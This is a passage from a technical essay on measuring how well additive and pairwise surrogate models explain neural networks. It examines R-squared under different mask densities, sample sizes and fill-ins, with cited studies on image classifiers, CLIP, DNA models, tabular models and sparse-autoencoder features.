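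$$0.729 \times 2.5^2 + 0.081 \times (0.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 1.5^2) + 0.009 \times 3 \times 0.5^2 + 0.001 \times 1.5^2 = 4.95,$$

and R-squared is 1 − 4.95/9.838 = 0.50. The pairwise model from density 1/2 is off by 0.5 on every mask, so its mean squared error is 0.25 at any density, and it scores 0.97.

Fitting at density 0.9 and testing at density 1/2 is worse than the reverse. The best additive model at density 0.9 is $-7.45 + 7.04a + 6.04b + 4.24c$, which predicts −7.45 for the empty picture, where the output is 0. That picture occurs once in a thousand masks at density 0.9 but once in eight at density 1/2, where the model's mean squared error of 10.84 exceeds the variance of 9.

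| Model | Fitted at density | R-squared at 0.5 | R-squared at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Additive | 0.9 | −0.20 | 0.95 |
| Pairwise | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pairwise | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.999 |

One function of three switches thus gives R-squared values from −0.20 to 0.999. The R-squared of an additive explanation of a network has no definite meaning unless we state the density of the masks used for fitting and for testing.

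High densities do not always make the fit easier. Marichal and Mathonet's example of majority voting applies directly to images. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three regions are kept, and 0 otherwise. At density 1/2, the additive model has an R-squared of 0.75. Adding pairs does not improve it, because the interaction between two regions is 1 without the third region and −1 with it, which averages to zero. At density 0.9, the additive model's R-squared drops to 0.32, while the pairwise model's rises to 0.89. When most regions are visible, removing any one of them usually changes nothing, because the other two are enough. The main effects almost vanish, and most of the remaining variance comes from masks that remove two regions at once. An image with a lot of redundant evidence may behave the same way.

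A high R-squared is also weak evidence that the approximation is accurate on the unmasked picture. The additive model from density 1/2 predicts 7.5 for that picture, but the output is 10. With 50 regions, the unmasked picture has practically no weight in an R-squared at density 1/2. The error on it deserves a separate mention because its prediction is the one we wanted to explain.

### Missing interactions and too few masks

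These calculations use every possible mask. With a real picture we have a few hundred or a few thousand, and the coefficients are only estimates. Let $g^*$ be the best formula of the chosen order and $\hat g$ the one we actually fitted. The error on new masks of the same density then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(F-\hat g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(F-g^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(g^*-\hat g)^2\big].$$

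The structural error, $\mathbb{E}[(F-g^*)^2]$, comes from interactions missing from the formula. The sampling error, $\mathbb{E}[(g^*-\hat g)^2]$, comes from too few masks. There is no cross term, because the formula's terms can't explain any of the error left by the best formula. More masks reduce only the sampling error. Adding pairs reduces the structural error if the regions interact, but it usually increases the sampling error because there are more coefficients to estimate.

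*The Query Channel* (2026) points out that any departure of the network from a linear formula acts like noise when we estimate the region effects. An interaction missing from the formula raises the output on some masks and lowers it on others, and in the regression, this variation is indistinguishable from chance. We therefore need more masks for a network with strong interactions, even if we only want its region effects.

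A rough rule from regression theory says how many. With $k$ coefficients and $M$ masks, the expected error on new masks is about

$$\frac{M-1}{M-k-1}$$

times the structural error. (The rule is exact for bell-curved predictors with independent noise, so for masks it is only a guide.) The pairwise model for a 4 × 4 grid has 137 coefficients, which gives a factor of 7.2 with 160 masks and 2.2 with 256.

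*Behavioral Compositionality* provides a check, because it fits a model with the same number of coefficients. The model's unexplained share of the variance fell from 0.031 with 160 masks to 0.009 with 256, a ratio of 3.4, close to the 3.3 that the rule predicts. If the rule is right, the structural part is about 0.004, and sampling error accounts for more than half of the unexplained variance even with 256 masks.

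Fitting to too few masks inflates the R-squared measured on those same masks. If we replace the network's outputs with random numbers and fit 137 coefficients to 160 masks, the average R-squared on those masks is 0.86. R-squared on the fitting masks is therefore almost useless unless there are many more masks than coefficients.

To find out which error dominates, we can increase the number of masks and watch R-squared on held-out masks. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this in *ProxySPEX* for language models and for CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. For an input with $n$ regions or words, they used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, which is 768 to 3,072 when $n$ is 64. The R-squared of the additive model, which they fitted by sparse regression, levelled off as the number of masks grew, so the model's remaining error was probably structural.

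SPEX, an earlier method from the same group, can represent interactions among several regions, but because of sampling error it matched the additive model only with the larger numbers of masks. ProxySPEX, which fits boosted decision trees to the outputs and then extracts the interactions from the trees, beat the additive model with few masks and kept improving after the additive model had stopped. Comparing the methods at only one number of masks could have led to the wrong conclusion about interactions, since a method that includes them can do worse than an additive model just because it needs more data.

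### Four test sets

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises anyone who explains a network by perturbing its inputs to report the distribution of the perturbations, and it lists a local R-squared as a useful check. At least four test sets are in use or would be informative for region effects, and a high R-squared on one does not imply a high R-squared on another.

- New masks of the same image, drawn in the same way as the fitting masks. This is the most common test. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use 10,000 masks per input at density 1/2, and Butler and colleagues use 1,000.
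- Masks of the same image at another density. These show whether the coefficients still hold when more or less of the picture is visible. In the three-region example, this test lowered the additive model's score from 0.81 to 0.50.
- Held-out images. This test needs an explanation model that applies to more than one input, such as a sum of one function per column of a table, or a model like FastSHAP that produces effects for any picture. If we fit a separate formula to each new picture, we are back to testing on masks of the same image.
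- Images from a shifted source, such as another camera or another hospital.

Eshbaugh tested on shifted data using a table of Californian house prices. He trained a network on the middle 80% of incomes and measured how well a linear formula matched it. R-squared was about 0.65 on that middle group and on the richest tenth, but 0.29 on the poorest tenth. He attributes the drop to the network being more nonlinear there. R-squared could also have dropped because the network's output varied less among the poorest tenth, which would make the same error a larger share of the variance. The mean squared error against the network would help distinguish between these explanations and is easy to report.

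The fill-in belongs in the description of the test set too, since R-squared depended on it in the experiments of Danese and colleagues.

### Pooling images

When a paper explains many images, pooling all their masks into one test set can give a poor explanation a high R-squared. Suppose that a network's logit for "airliner" averages 10 over the masks of one photograph and 0 over the masks of another, with a variance of 1 in each case. We fit each photograph separately and explain only 20% of its variance, so the mean squared error is 0.8. If we pool the masks, the difference between the photographs adds 25 to the variance, for a total of 26. The pooled R-squared is 1 − 0.8/26 = 0.97.

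Almost all of this comes from the two constants. They alone would give an R-squared of 0.96, but they don't show which regions matter. To check whether the region effects are right, we need to compute R-squared for each image and then summarise the values.

Kang and colleagues do this and report the average. But if one image's logit barely changes under masking, the denominator of R-squared is close to zero, and a small error can produce a very negative score that dominates the average. A median avoids this problem. Plotting every image's score would be better still, because it would show how many images the method fails to explain.

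### Logits and probabilities

R-squared does not change if we add a constant to the network's output or double it, because the squared error and the variance change by the same factor. But converting logits to probabilities is nonlinear, so it can change R-squared. In the earlier case of two regions that each add 2 to a logit, the additive model fits the logits exactly, with an R-squared of 1, while the best additive fit to the probabilities has an R-squared of 0.86.

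With a confident classifier the difference can be much larger. Logits of 8 and 15 both give a probability above 0.999 against the same rival class, so a region that moves the logit from 8 to 15 has almost no effect on the probability. Most of the variance in probability then comes from the masks on which the classifier loses confidence, and R-squared mainly measures how well the formula predicts the classifier's output on those masks.

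Published R-squared values are therefore hard to compare, since studies compute them for different outputs. Kang and colleagues use the logit for text classifiers. For text generators, they use the log-probability of the network's original answer, averaged over its words. For CLIP, Butler and colleagues use the contrastive loss, which the network is trained to minimise.

### Correlation and rank agreement

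Some papers report the correlation between the formula's predictions and the network's outputs instead of R-squared. For the additive model fitted at density 1/2 and tested at 0.9, the correlation is 0.97, but R-squared is only 0.50. The model's predictions average 6.6, while the network's outputs average 8.1, and the region effects of 4, 3 and 2 are about half of what they should be. Neither fault lowers the correlation, because shifting or stretching the predictions does not change it. The squared correlation, 0.95, is the R-squared we would get after correcting the predictions with the best possible shift and stretch. Some software reports squared correlation as R-squared, so it is worth checking which one a paper reports.

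Rank correlation is an even looser measure, because it compares only the order of the masks. The same additive model puts no two of the eight masks in the wrong order, although it breaks two ties in the network's outputs. The order may be all that matters for choosing which regions to remove to lower the logit the most, but it is of little use for predicting how far the logit will fall.

A formula can also have a high R-squared but rank masks poorly. Suppose that one region adds 10 to the logit and all the others together contribute a variance of 0.25 at density 1/2. A formula that includes only that one region's effect has an R-squared of 0.99, but it predicts the same logit for every mask that keeps the region, so it cannot rank those masks.

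High R-squared rules out large mistakes in the ranking. If a formula puts two masks in the wrong order, its errors on them must differ by at least the true difference between the outputs. *Behavioral Compositionality* uses this to show that, among randomly drawn pairs of masks, the pairs that the formula reverses or ties account for at most 1 − R² of the total squared difference between outputs. At an R-squared of 0.99, that share is at most 1%, but the formula can still reverse any number of pairs whose outputs are nearly equal.

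## How well do region effects and pairs fit image networks?

Danese and colleagues found that region effects explained about 60% of the variance in the logits of ResNet-50 and VGG16 on ordinary photographs. Some of the remaining 40% is sampling error, and much of the rest presumably comes from interactions. R-squared alone doesn't show how much each contributes, so experiments that test additivity in other ways are helpful.

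### Networks that are additive by design

In an ordinary classifier, distant parts of a picture can affect each other through the hidden layers. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built a classifier in which this cannot happen. Their network, BagNet, computes a score for each label from a small square window of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. It repeats this for windows all over the picture and averages the scores. If $x_w$ is the content of window $w$ and there are $W$ windows, the logit is

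$$F(x) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w} h(x_w).$$

The same function $h$ applies to every window, so their arrangement makes no difference. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image containing only five separate wheels would therefore be stronger evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. The correct label was among BagNet's five highest-scoring labels for 87.6% of the pictures with 33-pixel windows and 80.5% with 17-pixel windows. The second figure equals the performance of AlexNet, a well-known deep network from 2012. A sum of small local effects can therefore solve much of the task. The sum also makes it easy to trace which parts of a picture led to a label. For example, BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up in the photographs.

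BagNet is additive in its windows, but not necessarily in the regions we choose. The function $h$ is a deep network, so any pixels inside one window can interact. If we cut a picture into 16-pixel squares, a 33-pixel window always touches a 3 × 3 block of them, so the logit can contain interactions among up to nine squares. Two squares are guaranteed not to interact only if no window touches both.

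The logits of the three BagNets correlate with those of VGG-16 at 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88, in order of window size. The corresponding R-squared values are 0.49, 0.62 and 0.77 when the BagNet logits are shifted and scaled to fit VGG-16's as well as possible. These values do not measure how closely a sum of window scores could fit VGG-16. Brendel and Bethge trained the BagNets on the correct labels, and training them on VGG-16's logits might give a closer match. On the other hand, any two good classifiers will agree to some extent because both recognise most of the objects. Brendel and Bethge treat the correlations only as a first hint.

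They also shuffled the content of pictures, since rearranging the windows does not change the average of their scores. For VGG-16 they used an algorithm that generates a new picture with the same hidden-layer statistics as the original but a scrambled layout. Accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these pictures hard to recognise. This shows that VGG-16 depends little on layout, which is a weaker property than additivity. For example, a network that output "bicycle" only when a picture contained two wheels would ignore layout completely, but the wheels would interact strongly.

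BagNet's scores also predicted well which parts of a picture matter to other networks. Brendel and Bethge masked 8-pixel squares in order of BagNet's scores and recorded the probability of the leading label in VGG-16, two ResNets and a DenseNet. The scores identified the relevant parts better than several popular attribution methods, even though those methods had full access to the network being tested. The networks evidently respond to similar parts of a picture, but this experiment does not test whether the effects of those parts are additive.

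### Do the effects of separate patches add up?

BagNet's formula implies something that we can check on any network. Suppose we alter several patches that are so far apart that no window touches two of them. The joint change in the logit must then equal the sum of the changes from altering each patch alone:

$$F(x) - F\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[F(x) - F(x + \delta_i)\big],$$

where $\delta_i$ is the alteration to patch $i$.

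Brendel and Bethge divided pictures into square patches and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour. For example, a 224×224-pixel picture has 64 patches of 28×28 pixels, of which 16 are replaced. They recorded the change in the logit when these patches were replaced all together and one at a time, then computed the correlation between the joint change and the sum of the single changes. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

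Errors of scale do not affect a correlation, and they are likely here because photographs contain a lot of duplicate evidence. Removing one patch may change a classifier's output only slightly, while removing a quarter of the picture may change it a great deal. If the joint change were always twice the sum of the single changes, the correlation would be 1, but the additive prediction would always be half the true change, and its R-squared could be negative.

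A regression on random masks would correct part of this error, as in the example of the two tumour spots. A network could therefore fail this test on R-squared and still have a good additive fit at density 1/2.

We also learn little about individual pairs from the test. Apart from its sign, the difference between the two sides of the equation is the sum of every interaction among the 16 patches, including 120 pairwise ones, so positive and negative interactions can cancel. Since the removed patches are never next to each other, the test also leaves out interactions between neighbours, which may well be the strongest.

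### Masks that resemble crosswords

Random masks with a black or grey fill-in cause a further difficulty. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed more and more 16-pixel squares from photographs and recorded how often ResNet-50 still gave the right label. They removed the squares either in random order or starting with the most important, according to an existing set of maps that mark the relevant parts of each picture. If every square had its own separate effect, removing the important squares first should do more damage. With black and grey it did less, as we can see from the accuracy averaged over all amounts of removal:

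| What replaces the squares | Random order | Most important first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Nothing (layer masking) | 0.577 | 0.484 |

The maps do not come from ResNet-50 itself, so their order need not match the true effects exactly. But Balasubramanian and Feizi have a better explanation, which is that removing scattered squares makes a picture look like a maze or a crossword, both of which are ImageNet labels. The important squares tend to lie together, so removing them leaves a solid hole. When they cut the pictures into irregular superpixels instead, removing the important ones first did more damage, whichever fill-in they used.

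The crossword pattern of grey squares appears only when many squares are missing, so its effect on the network's prediction is a higher-order interaction in an explanation model, even though the pattern is unrelated to the object in the photograph. A poor additive fit with grey squares may therefore partly reflect the network's response to the pattern.

Layer masking, the method in the last row, avoids the pattern by running the network only on the kept part of the picture. Each layer receives the mask along with its usual input. The method fills a narrow margin around the kept part with averages of nearby values to avoid a sharp edge, and discards everything beyond that margin. At the end, the network averages its features over the kept positions only. ResNet-50's accuracy stayed above 70% with half of the squares removed at random.

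The fill-in also affected how useful the region effects were. Balasubramanian and Feizi ran LIME on 512 pictures, each divided into 196 squares, using 500 masks per picture. They then covered the 20 squares with the highest effects in grey, which should lower accuracy a lot if the effects are right. Accuracy was 0.609 when the effects came from grey masks and 0.334 when they came from layer masking. Layer masking was therefore better than grey masks at finding the squares that lower accuracy when covered in grey. This is probably because one more grey square hardly changes ResNet-50's output once it has misclassified the picture as a crossword, so most grey masks carry little information about the object.

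Accuracy also depends on training. With grey squares in random order, a ResNet-50 trained on pictures that included grey patches had an average accuracy of 0.723, compared with 0.240 for the ordinary version. Vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, are also less sensitive to missing regions. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that DeiT, a vision transformer, was more robust than ResNet-50 even with layer masking, and they cite earlier work in which vision transformers kept up to 60% accuracy with 80% of the picture blacked out.

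This does not show that an additive model fits transformers better. A network can stay accurate because its region effects add up to a large margin, or because any one of several parts is enough, which means strong negative interactions. Accuracy can be the same in both cases, so we would need the additive model's R-squared on the logits to tell them apart.

### How much error do interactions remove?

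*Feature Interaction Interpretability* (Tsang, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which shares an author with Archipelago, measured this fit for ResNet-152 on 40 random test photographs. The researchers divided each photograph into superpixels and filled the removed ones with average colour. For each photograph, they used 5,000 masks to fit the explanation, 500 to decide when to stop adding terms and 500 to test it. They drew each mask as LIME does, by first choosing how many superpixels to remove, with every number equally likely. Unlike masks at density 1/2, these leave anything from a nearly complete picture to a nearly empty one.

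They began with region effects alone and then added interactions, strongest first, until the error on the validation masks stopped falling. Adding all the selected interactions roughly halved the mean squared error on the test masks, from 1.9 to 0.9. The strongest interaction alone reduced it only to 1.7, so in these photographs the departure from additivity came from more than one group of superpixels.

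We cannot convert these errors to R-squared without the variance of the logits. If the variance were 10, R-squared would rise from 0.81 to 0.91. If it were 3, R-squared would rise from 0.37 to 0.70. An additive model might be acceptable for many purposes at an R-squared of 0.81, but hardly at 0.37. The square root of the mean squared error is in logits, so we can still tell that the typical error fell from about 1.4 to 0.9 logits.

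The final error of 0.9 is for an explanation whose interactions can involve any number of superpixels, not just pairs. A small neural network fits each interaction, so the explanation can include complicated effects within a group. A pairwise model's error could be higher because it has no higher-order terms, or lower because it includes pairs that the selection left out.

The interactions also included parts of pictures that the strongest region effects missed. In a photograph of a shark, the detected interactions included the fin, but LIME's five most important superpixels did not. Tsang and colleagues found that the interactions often formed one connected region, which suggests that superpixels sometimes split an object into pieces that matter only together. Some of the interactions in a fit may therefore come from how we divided the picture, and they would become main effects if the regions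 were larger.

### Sobol' indices for each region

Sobol' indices show how much each region takes part in interactions without our having to decide in advance which groups of regions to include. We can estimate the indices by redrawing parts of a mask.

For the total index of region $i$, we draw a random mask $z$, record the output, redraw only the switch for region $i$ to get a new mask $z'$, and record the output again. Half the average squared difference is the variance that involves the region:

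$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(F(z)-F(z'))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(F \mid z_j,\ j\neq i)\big].$$

In the three-region function, redrawing the switch for $a$ at density 1/2 changes it half the time. When it does, the squared change in the output averages 22, so the result is ½ × ½ × 22 = 5.5, which matches the earlier calculation. To get the variance of region $i$'s main effect, we instead keep its switch, redraw all the others, and take the covariance between the original and new outputs.

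These estimates need many runs of the network. With 50 regions and 100 starting masks, the total indices alone take 5,100 runs. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the work on Sobol' indices for images, uses quasi-Monte Carlo sequences, which spread the masks more evenly than random draws do. According to the thesis, this halved the computing time compared with the best existing methods.

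Fel also tested attribution maps on people who were trying to understand what a network does. The maps helped them find biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. One of Fel's explanations is that a map shows where the important regions are but not what the network recognises there. A higher R-squared would not solve that problem, because even if an additive model fitted perfectly, a large effect for a patch of fur would not show whether the network responds to its colour or its texture.

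### One formula for 200 species of bird

In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu tackled the harder problem of using one formula for many photographs, which showed 200 bird species from 37 families. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and three restricted versions of it. The most restricted version's output is a sum of terms that each depend on a single patch. In the other two, each term depends on a block of 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 neighbouring patches.

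| Model | Accuracy on species | Accuracy on families |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| Single patches | 33.2% | 53.7% |
| 2 × 2 blocks | 45.8% | 66.3% |
| 3 × 3 blocks | 46.8% | 66.8% |

The single-patch model identifies bird species correctly about half as often as ResNet-50, a gap of 31.8 percentage points. Blocks of 2 × 2 patches close 12.6 points of that gap, but 3 × 3 blocks close only one more point, even though they can represent any interaction among nine neighbouring patches. If these models are close to the best of their kind, most of the remaining gap must come from interactions between parts of the bird that are further apart, such as the bill and the tail.

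Enouen and Liu likewise suggest long-range or higher-order interactions, but add that a different design for the restricted models might do better. BagNet makes this plausible, since it reached high accuracy on ImageNet with small windows. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because a picture counts as correct in BagNet's score if the right label is among the top five, and many ImageNet labels are easier to tell apart than similar birds.

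Enouen and Liu take the gap in accuracy as strong evidence that additive explanations oversimplify the ResNet. I think this overstates the evidence, because the experiment compares how often the models name the right bird, not how closely they reproduce the ResNet's logits. Suppose the ResNet gives two similar gulls logits of 10.2 and 10.0 and every other species 0. An approximation that swaps those two logits names the wrong gull, yet its R-squared across the 200 logits is above 0.99. Two models can also both name the right bird with very different logits.

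The result also concerns a single formula for all birds, which must give a red patch on the head the same effect in every species. That formula can have a large gap in accuracy even if an additive formula fits the masks of each photograph well.

The block models also don't show how well a pairwise model would do. A 7 × 7 grid of patches has 1,176 pairs, of which only 156 fit inside a 2 × 2 block and 396 inside a 3 × 3 block. A pairwise model would include all 1,176, so it could link the bill to the tail, but it would have no terms for the triples and larger groups that the blocks allow. We would need to train it on the same bird images, or preferably on the ResNet's logits, to find out which kind of interaction matters more.

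### Matching pictures with words

For CLIP and similar networks, such as SigLIP, we can predict from the design that pairs will matter. These networks have one encoder for pictures and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. We can see why this creates interactions by leaving out the cosine's division by the lengths of the lists and supposing that both encoders are perfectly additive. Let $z_i$ switch patch $i$ on or off and $t_j$ do the same for word $j$. The score is then

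$$\Big(u_0 + \sum_i z_i u_i\Big)\cdot\Big(v_0 + \sum_j t_j v_j\Big) = u_0\cdot v_0 + \sum_i z_i\, u_i\cdot v_0 + \sum_j t_j\, u_0\cdot v_j + \sum_{i,j} z_i t_j\, u_i\cdot v_j .$$

The last sum contains an interaction between each patch and each word, so a pairwise model fits this ideal case exactly and an additive model generally cannot. Real encoders are not additive, and dividing by length adds more interactions, so patches also interact with each other, as do words.

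*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* fits a pairwise model with all three kinds of pair. In one example, the strongest interaction is between the word "doll" and a patch showing the word "dollar". An additive model could show that the word and the patch both raise the score, but not that the network connects them.

The separate encoders also save a lot of computation. Encoding 1,000 masked pictures and 50 masked captions takes only 1,050 encoder runs, and combining each picture with each caption gives 50,000 scores. These scores are less informative than 50,000 independent ones because they reuse the same masks, but the savings let the paper's experiments use about two million scores per explanation. In a timing test on SigLIP-2, the method cut the time spent running the network by a factor of more than 20 and the total time by a factor of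 about five.

The paper uses a pointing game to test whether the explanations connect the right words and patches. It combines four photographs into one picture, such as a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, and writes a caption that names one to four of them. A word should have positive interactions with the patches of the object it names and negative interactions with the other patches. The score is the share of the total interaction strength that has the expected sign.

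| Explanation of CLIP | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (no pairs) | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Pairwise model, density 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| XCLIP (patch–word pairs only) | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Random explanations score 0.25. Methods without pairs must score poorly when the caption names all four objects, because they give each patch the same number for every word. If all the patches have positive effects and each quarter of the picture has the same total effect, only a quarter of the total falls on the object that a given word names. The test therefore confirms that we need pairs to connect words with patches, but it does not measure how accurately the pairwise model predicts the network's output.

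XCLIP has the highest score with four objects, but it did poorly when the paper used it to choose which patches and words to remove from 1,000 captioned photographs. The paper attributes this to XCLIP's lack of main effects and of pairs within the picture or within the caption. The full pairwise model did better, and could even find parts whose removal raised the similarity.

The pairwise model fitted at density 0.7 performed better than the one fitted at density 0.3 when less than half of the input was missing, and worse when more than half was missing. The three-region function behaved similarly, so we would expect this pattern when a pairwise model leaves out some higher-order interactions.

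The paper also concludes that smaller networks are generally easier to explain than larger ones. In the pointing game with one object, SigLIP-2 scored 0.90 in its smallest version, 0.86 in a version with smaller patches and 0.80 in the largest. The older SigLIP did not decline with size, scoring 0.80 in the smaller of its two versions and 0.81 in the larger. The comparison is also hard because the number of patches differs between versions, from 49 in the smallest to 256 in the largest. An input with 196 patches and 30 words has 25,425 pairs, so for the larger versions the paper estimates only the patch–word pairs in this test. The lower scores could mean that larger networks have more higher-order interactions, or just that their pairwise interactions are harder to estimate.

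## Does the approximation work for DNA, text, tables and internal components?

A grid divides a photograph into regions regardless of what the photograph shows. Tables, DNA and text are already divided into columns, letters and words, which might make them easier to approximate. We can also switch the network's internal components on and off and fit the same formula to those switches. The coefficients then describe how the components combine rather than which parts of the input matter.

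For text inputs, Butler and colleagues found that additive fits stopped improving with more masks while fits with interactions kept improving, so words evidently interact. The other evidence on text below concerns the internals of language models.

### Tables: columns as inputs

Ferrere and colleagues trained four kinds of model on six public tables and approximated each model with functional ANOVA. They built each main effect from up to ten polynomial terms and each pairwise interaction from products of such terms. The models were a network with three hidden layers, boosted decision trees, an explainable boosting machine (set here to use main effects and ten pairwise interactions) and, for three of the tables, a neural additive model (which sums the outputs of one small network per column). The values below are the R-squared of each formula against the model's own outputs. An asterisk marks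 formulas with main effects only.

| Table | Rows | Columns | Network | Boosted trees | Explainable boosting | Neural additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 17,379 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 | – |
| Californian house prices | 20,640 | 8 | 0.88* | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94* |
| Census income | 48,842 | 14 | 0.94* | 0.91* | 0.90* | – |
| Electrical grid stability | 10,000 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00* |
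| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00* |
| Superconductors | 21,263 | 81 | 0.89* | 0.86* | 0.88* | – |

Every value is above 0.8, and for three of the networks main effects alone reach 0.88 to 0.94. But we can't assume the remaining variance comes from interactions. The neural additive model for house prices has no interactions, yet a formula with only main effects reaches just 0.94. The missing 6% must come from how Ferrere and colleagues estimate the curves, probably because a few polynomial terms cannot follow every sharp bend. The explainable boosting machine for house prices loses 11% even though the formula includes pairs. Part of the network's 12% loss on the same table may therefore be unrelated to interactions.

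The diabetes results need more caution than the others. With five polynomial terms per column, the pairwise formula can include up to 741 terms for a table of 768 rows, so a high R-squared on the rows used for fitting would mean little. For the superconductor table, with ten terms per column, a formula with all pairs would have 324,811 coefficients, compared with 811 for main effects alone, which may be why Ferrere and colleagues left the pairs out.

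These fits also cover only rows that occur in the data, so they may fail on new combinations of values, as with the coastal pictures.

### DNA: a curve between the sum and the output

Proteins that control genes attach to short runs of DNA letters called binding sites. The protein AP-1, for example, binds to TGAGTCA. Some networks predict the activity of a stretch of DNA from its letters. *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024) introduced SQUID, a method for approximating these networks.

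SQUID starts from one stretch of DNA, mutates each letter with a probability of 10%, and records the network's prediction for each of 100,000 variants. A mutated letter becomes another letter rather than a blank, so nothing like the crossword pattern of grey squares can appear. SQUID then fits a sum with an effect for each letter at each position and, in the pairwise version, an interaction for each pair of letters. Unlike the formulas so far, it passes the sum through a learned curve $g$:

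$$\hat y = g(\phi), \qquad \phi = c + \sum_i a_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

The curve combines 50 S-shaped functions, and SQUID fits it jointly with the effects. A noise model allows the scatter around the curve to vary.

The curve matters because the effects of mutations saturate. For AP-1, Seitz and colleagues tested a network that predicts how accessible DNA is in human cells. Almost any two mutations in the binding site reduced the prediction to near the background level, so further mutations could reduce it only a little more.

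Suppose the prediction is 8 for an intact site, 2 after any one mutation and 0 after two or more. Each pair of mutations then has an interaction of 0 − 2 − 2 + 8 = 4. With these terms, a pairwise model would predict 8 − 18 + 12 = 2 for three mutations, but the output is 0, so the model would also need higher-order terms. But if $\phi$ is the number of mutations, a curve that maps 0 to 8, 1 to 2 and anything larger to 0 reproduces every output without interactions.

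For one real sequence, the squared correlation between the additive formula and the network was 0.58 without the curve and 0.86 with it. The curve helped across 50 sequences as well, although the version without it also had a simpler noise model. With the curve, however, we can no longer read an effect directly as a change in the output. An effect of −2 may lower the prediction a lot where the curve is steep and hardly at all where it is flat.

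Seitz and colleagues also tested pairwise interactions on 50 sequences, each with two AP-1 sites 4 to 20 letters apart. The pairwise models predicted the network's outputs on test variants better than the additive models did, both with and without the curve. Within a site, the interactions between damaging mutations were strongly positive, because one such mutation is enough to prevent binding and a second does no further harm. Between sites they were negative. Damaging both sites lowered the output by more than the sum of the separate reductions, which means each site partly compensates when the other is damaged.

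In a sequence with three sites, every pair of sites had positive interactions of similar size when the model had no curve, but some interactions became negative when the curve was added. The network's response to losing sites saturated quickly, and without the curve, the pairwise terms had absorbed that saturation. An interaction table can therefore fit well and still mainly describe the shape of the output scale.

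Other pairwise terms seem more likely to reflect biology. Seitz and colleagues placed binding sites for two other proteins, Nanog and Sox2, in random DNA at varying distances, and the interaction between the sites rose and fell with the turns of the double helix. However, fitting became difficult for stretches longer than about 100 letters because of the number of pairwise coefficients. A stretch of 100 letters has 4,950 pairs of positions with 16 combinations of letters each, which gives 79,200 coefficients.

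The approximation can be more accurate than the network itself. Laboratories have measured the effect of nearly every single-letter change in 15 stretches of human DNA linked to disease. The predictions of Enformer, a large DNA network, had an average correlation of 0.450 with these measurements. For SQUID's additive effects, the average was 0.480 with the curve and 0.449 without it. Seitz and colleagues suggest that fitting many variants at once smooths out noise in the network's predictions. If so, some of what the formula fails to reproduce is noise, unlike in the insurance example.

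### Features inside a language model

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called its activation, which every layer updates. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each corresponds to something a person can recognise.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* tests whether the effects of such features add up. For each prompt, the experiment takes the 16 most active features at one position in one layer. If $h$ is the activation and $\delta_i$ the contribution of feature $i$, a mask changes the activation to

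$$h(z) = h - \sum_{i=1}^{16} (1 - z_i)\,\delta_i .$$

Everything else in the activation stays fixed, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The later layers then run as usual, and the measured output is a quantity such as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. Each prompt gets 384 masks at density 1/2, with 256 used to fit the formula and 128 to test it.

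The 18 settings combine three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) with six tasks. The tasks are copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying the indirect object of a sentence and comparing numbers. The additive model fits well in every setting, with a median R-squared over 1,000 prompts that ranges from 0.92 for pronouns in Llama to 0.98 for indirect objects in Mistral.

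Adding pairs still improves the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs on the test masks. It rises in all 18 settings, from an average of 0.978 to 0.996. The difference matters more when choosing the best combination of features. If we pick the test mask with the highest predicted output, its actual output falls short of the best available by 2.7% of the range with the additive model and 0.5% with pairs.

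To check whether the improvement comes merely from having 120 extra coefficients, the study also replaces the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples. The pairwise model ranks the masks better in all 18 settings, so the number of coefficients doesn't explain the improvement. However, a random fifth of the 560 possible triples could easily miss the important ones.

### The same activation in other coordinates

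The good additive fit could come from the later layers alone. If the output were a linear function of the activation, the effects of any set of directions would add up exactly. To test this, the study replaces the 16 contributions with random blends of them. The blends span the same space and have the same total, so only the units change.

A small example shows why this can matter. Suppose that three features each have strength 1 when kept and 0 when removed, and the later layers add up the three strengths but count negative ones as zero. The output is the number of features kept, which is perfectly additive. Now replace the contributions $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$ with

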